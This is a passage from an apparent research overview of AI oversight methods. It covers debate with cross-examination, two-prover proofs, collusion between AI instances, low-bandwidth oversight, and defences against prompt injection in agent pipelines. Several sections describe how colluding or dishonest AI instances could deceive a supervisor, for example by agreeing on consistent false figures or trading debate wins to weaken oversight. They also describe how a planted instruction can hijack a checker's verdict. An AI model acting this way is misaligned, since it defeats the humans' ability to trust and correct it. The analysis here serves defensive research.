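The team's remedy was *cross-examination*, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate. It works like this:

1. The system saves a copy of a debater each time it makes a statement.
2. Later, the opponent chooses one of these statements and writes a question about it, of up to 200 characters.
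3. The saved copy answers. Its context ends with the statement, so it doesn't know how the argument went on or which part the opponent is about to challenge.
4. The opponent can quote the question and answer to the judge instead of making an argument.

In the primes debate, the honest debater asks the copy to define "between 5 and 10" using the signs <, > and =. The copy answers that it means more than 5 and at most 10. The honest debater then challenges the count, because 7 is the only prime in that range. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have challenged the sum instead. If the copy gives different definitions on different occasions or avoids answering, the honest debater can show this to the judge by quoting its replies.

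The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes up little of the judge's time. A debater can ask the same question about ten times and choose which answer to quote. This helps expose a copy that gives inconsistent answers, but it could also hurt an honest debater that is unreliable. If an honest copy words its answer badly 5% of the time, the chance of at least one bad answer in ten is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A judge who sees only the quoted answer can't tell whether a bad answer is rare or typical, so it would be fairer to show the judge all ten answers.

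Beth Barnes said on the AI safety podcast AXRP (Filan, 2021) that questioning saved copies was one of the things that made debate seem much more promising to her. Human debaters can't be questioned this way, because nobody can save a copy of a person. With a language model, it takes very little work. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that a developer can remove the earlier debate messages from the model's context before asking the question. To clarify a particular statement, the developer would keep that statement and everything before it, and remove the rest.

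The same method would work outside debate. In the drug example, an instance might report a difference of 1 in the third trial without saying which drug did better, and later claim that it meant only the size of the gap. The orchestrator could ask a copy that has just written the report which drug did better. If the copy says A, the orchestrator can check that claim against the trial report.

### Teams of two

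To try cross-examination with people, the OpenAI team needed a substitute for saved copies. One option, when a debater gave an unexpected answer about a statement from an earlier round, was to return to that round, fix the answer and replay the debate from there. This relied on good faith, because a losing debater could keep asking to go back.

Barnes and colleagues also proposed a version with teams of two, which they had not tested. Debaters A and B argue while their partners, A* and B*, wait outside. A and B can write notes about what they mean, which the judge doesn't see. If A suspects that B has changed the meaning of an earlier statement, A can call a check. B* reads the debate and notes only as far as that statement, and then B and B* each answer A's question about it. A* reads the whole debate and both answers, and guesses which answer came from B*. If the guess is right, A's team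 wins. The two answers should look different only if B has adjusted its answer to suit the later argument.

Readers of the post found several flaws:

- A blind guess is right half the time. A team with a 20% chance of winning the debate should therefore call a check, even if a wrong guess means losing.
- A* reads the whole debate, but B* reads only part of it. The side that calls the check therefore gets to share more information with its partner, and might call one for that reason alone.
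- If each debate allows only one check, a dishonest team could use it early so that the honest team can't.
- The answers may differ only in style. "Dog" and "canine" usually mean the same thing, but sometimes the difference matters.

One reader suggested restricting the check to yes/no questions, with A's team winning if B and B* answered differently. A* would no longer need to guess, which would also remove the leak to A*. But B and B* could agree beforehand to always answer "yes". The questioner could counter this by asking one of them "Is the animal a dog?" and the other "Is the animal not a dog?", in random order, so that two answers of "yes" would contradict each other. The questioner could also phrase the question so that "yes" helped its own case. However, A could ask something so obscure that two honest partners would disagree about it.

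### What separation adds in theory

Mathematicians had studied the questioning of separated witnesses long before AI debate. In their version, a *verifier* with limited computing time has a yes/no problem that it can't solve alone. It questions a *prover*, which has unlimited computing power but may lie. To measure how much this helps, they compare the classes of problem that the verifier can settle:

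- *PSPACE* contains the yes/no problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. "Reasonable" means that the memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.
- *NEXP* contains the yes/no problems for which a "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time. For a problem of size 100, this could take 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or about 10³⁰, and the proof itself could be about as long.

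A verifier with one prover can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE. Babai, Fortnow and Lund (1991) proved in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols* that a verifier with two provers that can't communicate can settle exactly those in NEXP, which includes everything in PSPACE and which most researchers expect to be larger. Debate with a computationally limited judge also reaches PSPACE, and Barnes and colleagues give a proof that cross-examination raises this to NEXP.

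It helps to compare a prover with a book. A verifier can't read an exponentially long proof, but it could look up a few pages if the proof already existed in print. If it asks a single prover what page 7 contains, the prover can invent a page that fits its earlier answers and the questions so far. A second prover that hasn't heard those questions makes this risky. The verifier can therefore do the following:

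1. Ask the first prover for every page it wants to see.
2. Choose one of those pages at random and ask the second prover for it.
3. Reject the proof if the two answers differ.

If the verifier asked the first prover for N pages and that prover changed even one to suit the conversation, the verifier picks a changed page with probability at least 1/N. With 100 pages, the provers' chance of passing one round is at most 99%, so a single round gives poor protection. Their chance of passing 1,000 rounds is at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000.

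This forces the provers to act like a book with fixed pages, but the book may still be false. The harder part of Babai and colleagues' work was having the proof written in a form that makes errors easy to find, using low-degree polynomials. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a small share of points, so a prover that states a false one is likely to be wrong at a randomly chosen point.

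The theorem holds even if the provers "jointly agree on a strategy" before the questioning starts, as Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues (1988) allowed when they introduced the two-prover model in *Multi prover interactive proofs*. The verifier only has to prevent them from communicating while it questions them, because it chooses questions that are likely to expose any false answers they prepared. In the book-checking procedure, the provers can even talk between rounds, since each round gives the verifier a new chance of catching them, whatever happened before.

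### From unlimited provers to real models

The step from PSPACE to NEXP assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Later in 2020, in their follow-up, *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano called their earlier hope for debate overly optimistic. They now thought that, with realistic debaters, a judge could trust essentially only conclusions that the debaters had enough computing power to verify. A dishonest debater can also make an argument so long that nobody can find the flaw, and cross-examination doesn't solve this problem.

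Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras then designed debates in which the honest side can win with little more work than solving the problem would take, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In their example, which resembles the drug review, a researcher wants to combine studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, leaving out any with clear flaws in their methods. Debater A estimates, for each study, how likely a human reviewer is to find such a flaw. Suppose A excludes one study and estimates 3/4. If debater B disagrees, it stops the debate, and human raters judge that study. A wins if the share of raters who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4, and B wins otherwise.

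People therefore have to judge only one step of the review. The number of judgments they make does not grow with the review's length, as long as small changes in human judgment can't add up to a large change in the result. The method also assumes that people could have checked the whole argument, given enough time.

The debate sometimes needs a random number that neither debater can rig. To get one, each debater asks an isolated copy of the other for a number between 0 and 1, and the system adds the two and keeps the part after the decimal point, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. If either number is truly random and the other was chosen without seeing it, the result is random too. If one copy could see the other's number first, it could choose its own to produce any result it wanted.

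Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, work out how little of a debate the judge has to read. They also use the word cross-examination, but for a method without separate copies. One debater, Alice, writes down every step of a calculation, and the other, Bob, points to a step he says is wrong. If the calculation is a circuit of m simple operations, the judge needs to read at most

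log₂(m) + 3

bits. For a circuit of about a million operations, this is 23 bits: 20 to find the step Bob has chosen, one for its result and two for the inputs. But the judge reads so little only because Bob is looking for errors on the judge's behalf. If Alice and Bob are working together, Bob can point to a correct step and the judge will accept a false result.

### When separation prevents collusion

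If Bob does this deliberately, he and Alice are colluding. Instances can collude by sending each other messages, by following a plan made beforehand, or by each working out what the other will do. Keeping the instances apart prevents messages during the questioning. To argue that it also makes a prepared plan risky, a designer needs three premises:

1. The instances have no channel, so neither can learn what the other was asked or how it answered.
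2. They can't predict the questions, so they can't prepare only the answers they will need.
3. The supervisor can compare the answers well enough to recognise a contradiction.

If all three conditions hold, instances trying to deceive the supervisor must agree in advance on answers to every likely question or risk contradicting each other.

The first premise is stricter than it sounds, because a channel doesn't have to carry text. Babai and colleagues note that the timing of messages could convey information, and suggest fixing in advance when each message is sent and to whom. An AI system has other possible channels, such as a shared log or a tool whose output changes after one instance uses it. The supervisor can also pass information between instances by accident. If the supervisor asks the second instance, "The other reviewer says the difference is 1. Do you agree?", that instance learns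 what it needs to say to match the first.

A fixed questionnaire violates the second premise. Suppose two instances have prepared matching false answers to 90 of 100 possible questions and would contradict each other on the other ten. If the supervisor draws each question at random and puts it to both, the instances avoid a contradiction 35% of the time over ten questions (0.9¹⁰) and 12% of the time over twenty. If the supervisor always asks the same ten questions, the instances can prepare for those ten and avoid a contradiction every time.

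The third premise is easiest to meet when the answers are numbers or short facts. Two honest reviewers may give different reasons for thinking that a model is safe to deploy, or disagree about whether it is. A supervisor who treats every difference as evidence of lying will often wrongly accuse honest reviewers, but if the supervisor allows for differences of opinion, dishonest reviewers can use that to explain away their contradictions. It therefore helps to ask about specifics, such as which test results each reviewer relied on.

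Even if all three premises hold, a false story can be complete and consistent. In the drug example, two instances could agree to swap the figures for the third trial and report a fall of 9 mmHg on A and 8 on B. Their answers would match whether the supervisor asked for either fall, the difference between them, or the better drug. But because the instances have committed to definite figures, the supervisor can expose them by looking up one number in the trial report. Separate questioning works best when the supervisor can check at least a few answers independently.

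### Identical copies and shared files

Copies of one model may be able to collude without exchanging messages or agreeing on a plan. Two copies with the same weights and context will normally give the same answer if the system always picks the most likely next word. They may also give consistent answers to different questions, because each can predict the other's answer from what its own would be.

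This doesn't contradict the theorem about two provers, which already allows them to agree on any strategy beforehand, and having the same weights is one way to do that. It does weaken the common informal argument that separate witnesses who tell the same detailed story are probably telling the truth. Suppose two liars each invent three details, and each detail has ten equally plausible values. If they choose at random, all three details will match one time in 1,000. But copies of one model tend to favor the same values. If each copy picks one value 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, they match on one detail 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²) and on all three about 20% of the time. If they always pick the most likely value, they always match, so their agreement is no evidence that they are telling the truth.

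Barnes and colleagues worried about a related problem in training. Cross-examination rewards a debater for matching its own earlier copy while staying unpredictable to the opponent, which is also a copy. They compared this to two teams of two playing rock-paper-scissors, where all four players are copies and teammates must make the same move or lose. The players can't coordinate in secret, because any rule that lets teammates match each other also lets the other team predict their move and beat it. Barnes and colleagues thought this game had no stable solution, and that training might therefore produce strange or unstable behaviour.

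They also assumed that each debater knew everything the other knew, so that an honest debater could foresee how the dishonest one would answer. A reader objected that copies with different positions to defend would spend their effort on different things. One answer was to run both debaters on the same internal computation, so that they shared intermediate results as well as weights. That would make the honest debater better informed, but the two would no longer be separate. If both could write to the shared computation while answering questions, they could use it to collude.

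The risk from shared files also depends on when instances can write to them. If both instances can read a file that nobody changes after the questioning starts, it works like a plan made beforehand. It may contain a false story, but neither instance can use it to learn what the supervisor has just asked the other. If either instance can write to the file during the questioning, it can pass messages to the other. A supervisor can deal with this by freezing the shared files before choosing the questions. If the instances need to update their files between rounds, the supervisor should draw new questions for each round.

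### Would different systems collude?

If copies coordinate so easily, a designer could use different systems instead, as the researcher Eric Drexler argued in 2022. According to *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, collusion tends to become harder as the systems' abilities, knowledge, situations and roles become more varied and more opposed. Drexler's argument concerns superintelligent systems, which are far more capable than people, used to answer questions and check one another's answers.

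He lists six conditions that make collusion easier, each with an opposite that makes it harder:

| Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder |
|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems |
| It works even if some refuse | One refusal ruins it |
| Similar histories and aims | Different histories, opposing aims |
| Free communication | Few, restricted channels |
| Repeated decisions that others can observe | Single decisions that others can't observe |
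| Everyone knows the situation | Each system knows only part of it |

Drexler says that developers would have reason to create most of the conditions on the right anyway, because several different systems propose better answers than one does, and several different critics find more mistakes. He argues only that collusion isn't inevitable, so he needs just one workable design, and an example of another design that fails doesn't refute him.

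The second row of the table depends heavily on the rule for combining verdicts. If eleven critics review an answer and the supervisor accepts it when a majority approve, six colluding critics can get a bad answer accepted. If any one critic can trigger a closer look, all eleven have to collude. Adding critics therefore helps most when one objection is enough to trigger a closer look. One reader made a similar point about authoritarian leaders, who keep their inner circle small because a rebel in a larger group can more easily gather enough allies for a coup.

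Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, gave what he called the standard argument against relying on such arrangements. If twenty systems are much smarter than people and would all gain by cooperating, it is presumptuous to think people can make them betray one another. Each system could predict how the others reason and cooperate with those likely to cooperate in return. Only systems with exactly opposite goals would have nothing to gain from a deal, and Yudkowsky doubted that developers could control goals that precisely.

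Debate is supposed to give the debaters exactly opposite goals. If the winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1, they can't both gain from a deal, provided that training has given them no goal other than winning. But if each also gains 0.5 from some outcome outside the debate, such as weaker oversight, they could take turns winning to bring it about. Each would average 0 from the debates and still be 0.5 better off. Opposing rewards in training therefore make collusion less likely only to the extent that the trained systems' goals match those rewards.

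Drexler's main reply to Yudkowsky was that a system can perform tasks at a superhuman level without being an agent with long-term goals. A system trained to answer one question at a time may have no goal that bargaining with other systems would serve. If he is right, his proposal is safer when developers use narrow systems for short tasks than when they use agents that remember earlier work and pursue goals over weeks.

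Other readers doubted that developers could create the conditions Drexler described. Copies of a system may have no reason to betray one another. Large language models learn from much of the same text, so keeping them ignorant of their situation is hard, as is limiting how they communicate once they work over the internet. Drexler agreed that copies needed special care, and said that for some purposes a designer should count any number of copies as a single source of information. He added that restricting communication can still stop copies from coordinating on anything that depends on new information. A supervisor can also run a saved copy repeatedly under slightly different conditions, which makes some kinds of deception risky. Cross-examination uses saved copies in much the same way.

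Some people who accept Drexler's argument for large, carefully designed groups still expect two debaters to collude as they become more capable. His own conditions support this worry, because a debate between two copies has the fewest possible debaters, and they share the same training and read each other's arguments over repeated rounds. Only their opposing rewards and the need for both to take part work against collusion. A designer could do better by adding critics from other developers and letting any of them object. But those critics may still be similar, since Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that models from different developers often share errors.

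### Tests with trained provers

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) tested separate questioning with real models. A verifier, GPT-4o mini, received a programming task and a program that might contain a subtle bug. It could question one or two provers, both based on the stronger GPT-4o, before deciding whether the program was correct. With two provers, neither could see the other's conversation. Both aimed to get the program accepted whether or not it was correct, so they shared an interest in misleading the verifier. The researchers trained provers and verifiers over eight rounds.

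The verifier was about 11% more accurate than one trained to work alone, whether it had one prover or two. The second prover made more difference on the hardest programs. The researchers ran each test program ten times, and the version with two separated provers had the fewest programs that the verifier got wrong every time. A second prover should help here, because a prover that has found a reliable way to mislead the verifier will succeed repeatedly on the same program.

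However, a change to the training method also made the verifier working alone much more accurate, so part of the original gap came from how the researchers had trained it. With the new method, debate did particularly well on the hardest programs. In a simpler test, in which small networks had to decide whether two graphs had the same structure, one prover helped the verifier a great deal, but two didn't help. Hammond and Adam-Day suggest that good questioning was harder to learn with more than one prover.

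These results don't show how much the separation itself contributed, because the study had no version in which two provers with the same goal could read each other's messages. That comparison would be fairly easy to run, since only the channel between the provers would change. If the verifier accepted more faulty programs when the channel was open, the difference would measure what the provers gained from communicating. A third version, with a prover from another developer, would show whether diversity helped beyond separation. The experimenters would need to train the provers long enough for them to learn to use the channel, since models that haven't learned to collude would look safe in every version.

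The older models in this study may also have been poor at predicting each other. A designer can test newer models by giving separate copies a false claim to defend, without letting them confer, and measuring how often their invented details match. If the details match nearly as often as they would after the copies had agreed on a story, the supervisor should give their agreement little weight and put its effort into checking answers against the source documents.

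## Limiting what passes between subtasks

A designer who decides that one instance should receive another's result must still choose how much to send and in what form. The checker of the third drug trial could send the integrator the number −1, a paragraph explaining the number, or a full record of what it read and wrote. If the trial report contains the planted instruction described earlier, the full record will pass it on, and the paragraph may too. The number can't carry an instruction, although it may be wrong.

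### One input that corrupts many instances

Christiano's *Universality and Security Amplification* distinguishes this danger from ordinary unreliability. If each copy of a careful person behaves badly on one random day in a million, a large group can outvote the rare bad copy. But some inputs, which Christiano calls *attacks*, might make that person behave badly every time. An example is a clever argument for sabotaging the group's work. Showing an attack to ten copies corrupts all ten, so voting doesn't help. A corrupted copy can also repeat the attack in its output, exposing every copy that reads it.

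His proposed defence is to keep every message too simple to contain an attack. Suppose the group can break any question into pieces that are simpler than the simplest attack on one person. No member then reads anything complex enough to corrupt it, and the group can handle inputs that would corrupt any member alone. Christiano measures the complexity of a question Q as

k(Q) = −log µ(Q),

where µ(Q) is the probability that a certain random process for writing questions produces Q. With logarithms to base 2, a question that comes up one time in 1,024 has a complexity of 10 bits. Christiano says this can't be the right definition and expects a better one.

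A subquestion must leave something out to be simpler than its parent. For example, "When did [a] happen?" could belong to a question about the causes of the Great Depression or the consequences of the Spanish flu. Christiano calculates that if every question has 16 subquestions, each subquestion must leave out about five bits of information, so a reader has at most a one in 32 chance of guessing the parent. Hiding the original question, used earlier to keep out the user's bias, here makes the messages safer to read.

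### How small a message would have to be

A *high-bandwidth* overseer is a person who has between 15 minutes and a day to read as much of the input as possible, along with the results of any subtasks. Every message a *low-bandwidth* overseer receives, including the question and the subtasks' results, must come from a fixed, finite set.

Christiano felt fairly safe relying on 10⁸ questions not to contain an attack and fairly unsafe with 10³⁰, and he didn't know where in between attacks would appear. He was describing questions drawn at random. Treating his figures as the number of different messages an overseer could receive gives an idea of their size:

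| Possible messages | Bits | Random lowercase letters | Words from a list of 10,000 | Words of ordinary English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁸ (probably safe) | 27 | 5 or 6 | 2 | about 10 |
| 10³⁰ (probably unsafe) | 100 | 21 | 7 or 8 | about 38 |

The last column is larger because ordinary text is predictable, so most combinations of words never occur. The neutral brief in the drug example ("Report the fall on A minus the fall on B...") is 20 words long, which is already in the uncertain range.

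People could test the lower figure of 10⁸ questions. Christiano estimates that ten people, each producing a question every 30 seconds of the working week, would get through about 2 million a year. At that rate, 10⁸ questions would take 50 years. But he expects people trying to find attacks to succeed 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling does, which would shorten an equivalent search to between five years and three weeks. A search equivalent to 10³⁰ random questions would still take 5 × 10²⁰ years, even with the thousandfold gain.

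Testing a sample of 10⁸ questions from a larger set is weaker evidence than testing a complete list of 10⁸, because an attacker doesn't choose at random and can look for a question the testers missed. If the system accepts only the questions on the list and testers have tried them all, the attacker has nothing else to send.

### Forwarding material without reading it

Ought used *pointers*, which are references to other messages, to let participants ask about long documents despite a limit of ten words. A message in its system could contain pointers as well as text, so a participant could ask why the protagonist crashed the car in book #1, where #1 is a pointer, without putting the book in the question. Participants could open a pointer with a command or pass it on unopened.

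In the drug example, the orchestrator might be told that #1 is a list of trial reports and #2 is a question. It could reply, "Apply #2 to each item in #1." It would then have organised the review without seeing any of the reports or the instruction planted in one of them.

Some instance still has to open the reports. In Christiano's scheme, that instance would also see only a small piece at a time, and the instances would together work out what a report meant through many subquestions. Ought thought that low bandwidth made the work easier to automate and reduced one class of security weakness. But it expected the right bandwidth to be at least slightly higher than in its own examples, where most questions and answers were a sentence or two long.

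### Objections to low-bandwidth oversight

If an overseer can receive only finitely many messages, someone could record a person's response to each one and use the resulting table in place of the person. The table would be easier to inspect than the person's judgement. But anyone who doubts that a fixed table, consulted often enough, could settle hard questions should also doubt that the low-bandwidth overseer could. Christiano accepts that the two are equivalent. He calls the table a possible "core" for reasoning and considers finding a small one an important open problem. If amplification works well, he sees about a 50% chance that it will use a core people understand, and otherwise expects a messier one learned from humans.

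Another objection is that splitting a task can lose skills that people can use but can't explain. A translator who has learned French from thousands of examples may need to read a whole sentence to translate it. If no instance sees the whole sentence, the translation gets worse, and after enough rounds of splitting, the group may not know French at all and may only be able to suggest using a dictionary. Christiano is willing to lose such skills if the group can still learn to use outside sources, including human experts. But an attack could enter through any outside source, so he admits that this only moves the problem.

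Other researchers doubted that such a system could compete with AI trained without these limits. One suggested keeping the messages rich and filtering out strange inputs instead.

Christiano responded to doubts about whether seeing can be split into parts by describing a game he had played three times, based on an idea of Geoffrey Irving's. Two debaters argue about a picture that the judge can't see. One says it shows a cat because it has pointed ears. When challenged, the debater supports this with a simpler claim, such as that two lines meeting at 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background. This continues until they disagree about a single pixel, which the judge then looks at. Christiano thought an honest debater could win quite easily. He concluded that a group could also follow the chain of claims in reverse, from pixels to "cat".

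The game is better evidence that limited views can be used to check answers than that they can be used to find them. Both debaters were people who had seen the whole picture, so they knew which claims to make. A group that had never seen more than a few pixels would have to discover that the ears mattered. For oversight, checking may be enough, because the AI system under review has already produced an answer and can be made to defend it.

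Keeping messages small also doesn't guarantee that the group of instances behaves well. In Christiano's example, one instance answers "What does the user want?" and another answers "What behavior is best according to those values?" Each question looks harmless, but together the instances pursue an approximate description of what the user wants, possibly against the user's actual wishes.

### Quarantined readers in current systems

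Agents that read email and web pages now face Christiano's problem in practice, and many do nothing to limit what passes between subtasks. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined four widely used agents that run on users' own machines and found that all four put trusted and untrusted text in one shared context. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a message between agents should be "a bounded contribution rather than an unverified control signal".

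One way to limit what passes between subtasks is to have an instance without tools read the untrusted text and to restrict what it can return. In *SPA* (2026), this instance has no memory of the plan and must return one object in JSON, a format with labelled fields, that matches a schema fixed for that step. The schema can include a way to report failure, so the instance needn't invent an answer. The protection depends on the fields. A field for a whole number can't hold an instruction, but a "summary" field can hold any text, and the instance writing it may have followed instructions in the hostile text it read.

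*Trident* (2026) handles free text with something very like Ought's pointers. A planning model chooses the agent's actions, a second model reads untrusted data, and a third writes the rules on what the agent may do, using only trusted inputs. An ordinary program checks everything they produce. The planner might send a query about whether an email contains an invoice. Because the possible answers are "yes" and "no", the program passes the reply to the planner and counts one bit against a budget. A choice among 16 options would count as four bits. The planner receives any free text as a sealed reference, which it can insert into an email to the user but can't read.

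With a budget of β bits for answers and σ bits for signals such as failed queries, an attacker who controls the untrusted text can choose among at most

2^(β+σ)

courses of action, given the same trusted inputs and random choices. A total budget of 10 bits allows 1,024. This limit covers everything the planner learns from untrusted data during a task, so it is stricter than a limit of the same size on each message. It also holds even if the reading model has been completely taken over, whereas Christiano wanted to prevent any instance from being corrupted in the first place.

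Under attack, agents using *Trident* completed 54% to 74% of 45 tasks that required acting on untrusted content, depending on the model. On average, they completed more than agents using any other defence in the comparison. No attacks succeeded when a person could approve or refuse unusual actions. The drawbacks are the time this takes the person and the tasks left unfinished, though a model may fail some of those tasks even without restrictions.

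The budget limits how much information can pass from the untrusted text, but that information can still be false. In the paper's example, the agent pays a caterer's invoice. A trusted list supplies the bank account, but the amount appears only in the email, so the system can only cap it at $5,000. The same weakness matters more in oversight, where a checker may output only "accept" or "reject". That verdict fits in one bit, so an attacker who takes over the checker through an instruction in the source document can still choose the verdict they want.

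### Provenance labels

A system can also label each piece of information with its source and carry the label along to anything derived from it. If one of three trial reports came from an unknown website, the mean of their results would inherit the label "untrusted". Garby and Gordon (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, built an agent on this principle that resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 runs on a set of banking tasks. The agent was about as useful as CaMeL, a well-known defence that separates planning from reading, when CaMeL's policy checks were off. Turning those checks on halved CaMeL's usefulness.

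*APPA* (2026) points out that if labels can only become more restrictive, an agent that has read one untrusted page can be stuck for the rest of the task, because everything it does afterwards may depend on that page. One of its remedies is to inspect the page in a separate context, which keeps the main context clean. The designer must still decide what the separate context may return.

Labels also record only a message's origin. As *MESA* (2026) notes, verifying which agent sent a message doesn't establish whether that agent has been compromised or whether the message is true. If the third checker misreads the trial report, the label on its wrong figure will still correctly identify that checker as the source.

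### How far contamination spreads

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs and found a median of five recorded steps between an error's origin and its first symptom. Typically, one agent formed a false belief and sent it to another agent, which acted on it.

Wang (2026), in *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, measured how contamination spread through a pipeline of four GPT-4o-mini instances: a planner, an executor, a specialist and a validator. Each instance had its own instructions and context, and Wang gave contaminated material, such as a false fact or an unwanted preference, only to the planner. A different model judged whether each instance's output reflected that material. With no checks between stages, the planner's output was contaminated in 40 of 100 runs, the executor's in 47, the specialist's in 72 and the validator's in 75.

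In at least 35 runs, the validator's output was contaminated even though the planner's looked clean. The instances could affect one another through messages, tool results and a shared register of tools. A supervisor who read only the planner's output would have missed many of these cases.

Wang then repeated the experiment with a check at every handoff, again with 100 runs for each kind:

| Check at each handoff | Final output contaminated | At least one instance contaminated | All four contaminated |
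|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 78% | 39% |
| Comparison with reference outputs | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Automatic detection of anomalies | 4% | 60% | 0% |

The checks contained the contamination but often didn't prevent it. The perfect result also depended on reference outputs that Wang had generated before introducing the contamination, which a supervisor would rarely have. In a separate test of eight models, a fresh instance checked outputs without a reference, and contamination fell by 20% to 79%, with a median of 36.5%.

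Wang also tried narrower limits on GPT-4o-mini alone. Giving each tool call a fresh context reduced contamination from 75% to 50%. Filtering the output for suspicious patterns reduced it to 25%, as did a rule that text from tools could not override the system's instructions. Asking the model to check itself in the same context made no difference. We can't tell from these results how the limits affected useful work, because Wang withdrew earlier figures on this after finding that the surviving records couldn't support them. According to *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), earlier research found that defences against instructions that spread between agents can also make the agents worse at working together.

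### Checking at each handoff

Contamination can occur without an attacker. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) introduced 346 wrong numbers after the first stage of a four-stage pipeline for financial reports. A researcher extracted figures from company filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned these into prose, and a reviewer checked the prose for consistency. Each stage received only the previous stage's output.

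In the paper's illustration, the researcher gives a company's costs as $71.2 billion when the true figure is $63.1 billion. The analyst calculates an 8.3% increase from the wrong figure, and the writer attributes the increase to supply chain disruption. The reviewer, who has no filings to consult, approves the report. Without the sources, GPT-4o detected 72.0% of the wrong numbers in the researcher's output and 50.9% in the final report.

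A second experiment compared checks that used the same program to match numbers against known correct values:

| | No check | Check at the end | Check at each handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong numbers that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of them | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The comparison is less fair to the final check than it looks, because that check could only detect errors, while the checks at handoffs also passed corrections to the next stage. A final check that sent a faulty report back for revision might have done much better. The fall in GPT-4o's detection rate is better evidence for checking early, because it shows that the errors became harder to recognise as the pipeline rewrote them.

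The check at the first handoff caught 75.4% of the wrong numbers, and adding the other two checks raised that only to 76.9%. If the checks had missed errors independently, all three would have missed only about 10.6% of the wrong numbers, but they missed 23.1%. They tended to miss the same errors because they all used the same matching program, which had trouble with changes of unit and format.

The quality score fell. Only one of the 266 interventions rejected a correct number, but in 87 of them the next instance dropped the wrong figure without replacing it, which left a gap in the report. The size of the drop is uncertain. The final check couldn't alter a report, so the difference between 4.16 and 4.44 must come from something else, probably chance, and that difference is larger than the one between 4.16 and 3.93.

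### When later instances correct errors

*Hallucination Cascade* (2026) found that errors shrank along a chain of models. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues ran 500 chains of two or three models on topics such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each model received the original prompt and everything the earlier models had written, then wrote its own version. In the three-model chains, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 to 0.272. When they followed individual claims from one model to the next, 54.6% of transitions corrected or weakened a hallucinated claim and 7.3% made one worse.

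The improvement had a drawback here too, since factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769. Another 15.2% of transitions deleted a claim or "corrected" one that had been right. A chain can lower its score for unsupported claims partly by including fewer claims.

The order of the models may also explain part of the improvement. The average score for the first position is exactly GPT-5.3's average, and the average for the third is exactly Llama 3 70B's, so these two models apparently always held those positions. Llama might have scored better than GPT-5.3 even if it had gone first. Running the same chains in the opposite order would separate the effect of position from the effect of the model.

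Still, it makes sense that errors shrank in this experiment but survived in Singh and Pawar's. Jamshidi and colleagues' models had the original prompt and probably already knew a good deal about photosynthesis, while Singh and Pawar's analyst could learn a company's costs only from the researcher. A narrow message keeps hostile text away from the next instance, but it can also leave out the information that instance needs to notice a mistake.

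### What a message format filters out

*Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) tested whether the format itself makes a difference. Each chain started with a brief containing twelve facts, such as who was responsible for a task. Six instances in turn read the previous message and restated it in the same format. The formats included free prose, prose with an instruction to keep every fact and copy names and numbers exactly, and JSON with six fixed fields.

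With a strong model, every format preserved at least 97.3% of the facts. Plain prose with the instruction preserved all of them and used 26% fewer tokens than JSON. Qwen2.5 1.5B, a very small model, lost many more facts. Its first JSON message kept only 80.0% of them, compared with 96.2% for prose with the instruction. But over the remaining steps, JSON lost 4.7 points, while prose with the instruction lost 14.5 and free prose lost 21.8. The fixed fields made the facts harder for the small model to write down at first but easier to copy afterwards.

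The formats also made errors easy to copy. Zeng replaced one person's name with a wrong one halfway along the small model's chains, and the wrong name reached the end in 83% to 100% of them, depending on the format (97% for JSON). No format could have recovered the right name, because nothing else in the message implied it. The error didn't detectably damage the other facts in any format.

Format checks therefore catch malformed messages and can exclude instructions, but they let through false statements that are correctly formatted. *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found a similar gap in checks that only monitor whether a system runs normally. In 15.3% of the paper's runs, the system appeared to work normally but gave a wrong answer.

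An error is detectable only if the message includes something to compare the result with. The third checker could return three numbers, the fall on A, the fall on B and the difference, and a pointer to the table they came from. A program can confirm that 8 − 9 is −1, and the integrator can have a fresh instance follow the pointer and reread the two falls. The integrator never has to read the report, so no free text from the report enters its context.

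## When a part cannot be judged without the whole

A fresh instance can usually confirm a fall of 8 mmHg from one table, because the rest of a trial report rarely changes what the table means. Other claims depend on remarks scattered through a document, and an instance that sees only one passage may misjudge them however carefully it reads. In the 2023 experiment on factored decomposition, answering subquestions in separate contexts lowered accuracy by only 3.8 points, but a typical subquestion there could be answered with a single fact. In 2020, Ought tried the harder task of having people judge arguments about a text they had not read.

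### Judging an argument one step at a time

In each trial, an expert read a randomly chosen film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert chose a claim that they were at least 90% sure was true or at least 90% sure was false. They then argued for it by building a *claim tree* of subclaims and supporting quotations. A second expert read the review and added quotations meant to undermine each step.

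Ought made three versions of each tree. Depth 0 was the claim alone, and depth 1 added quotations for and against it. At depth 2, subclaims supported the main claim, and each subclaim had its own quotations. Some depth-2 judges read one subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others read the main claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely the main claim was to be true if all the subclaims were. None of them saw the review or the other steps.

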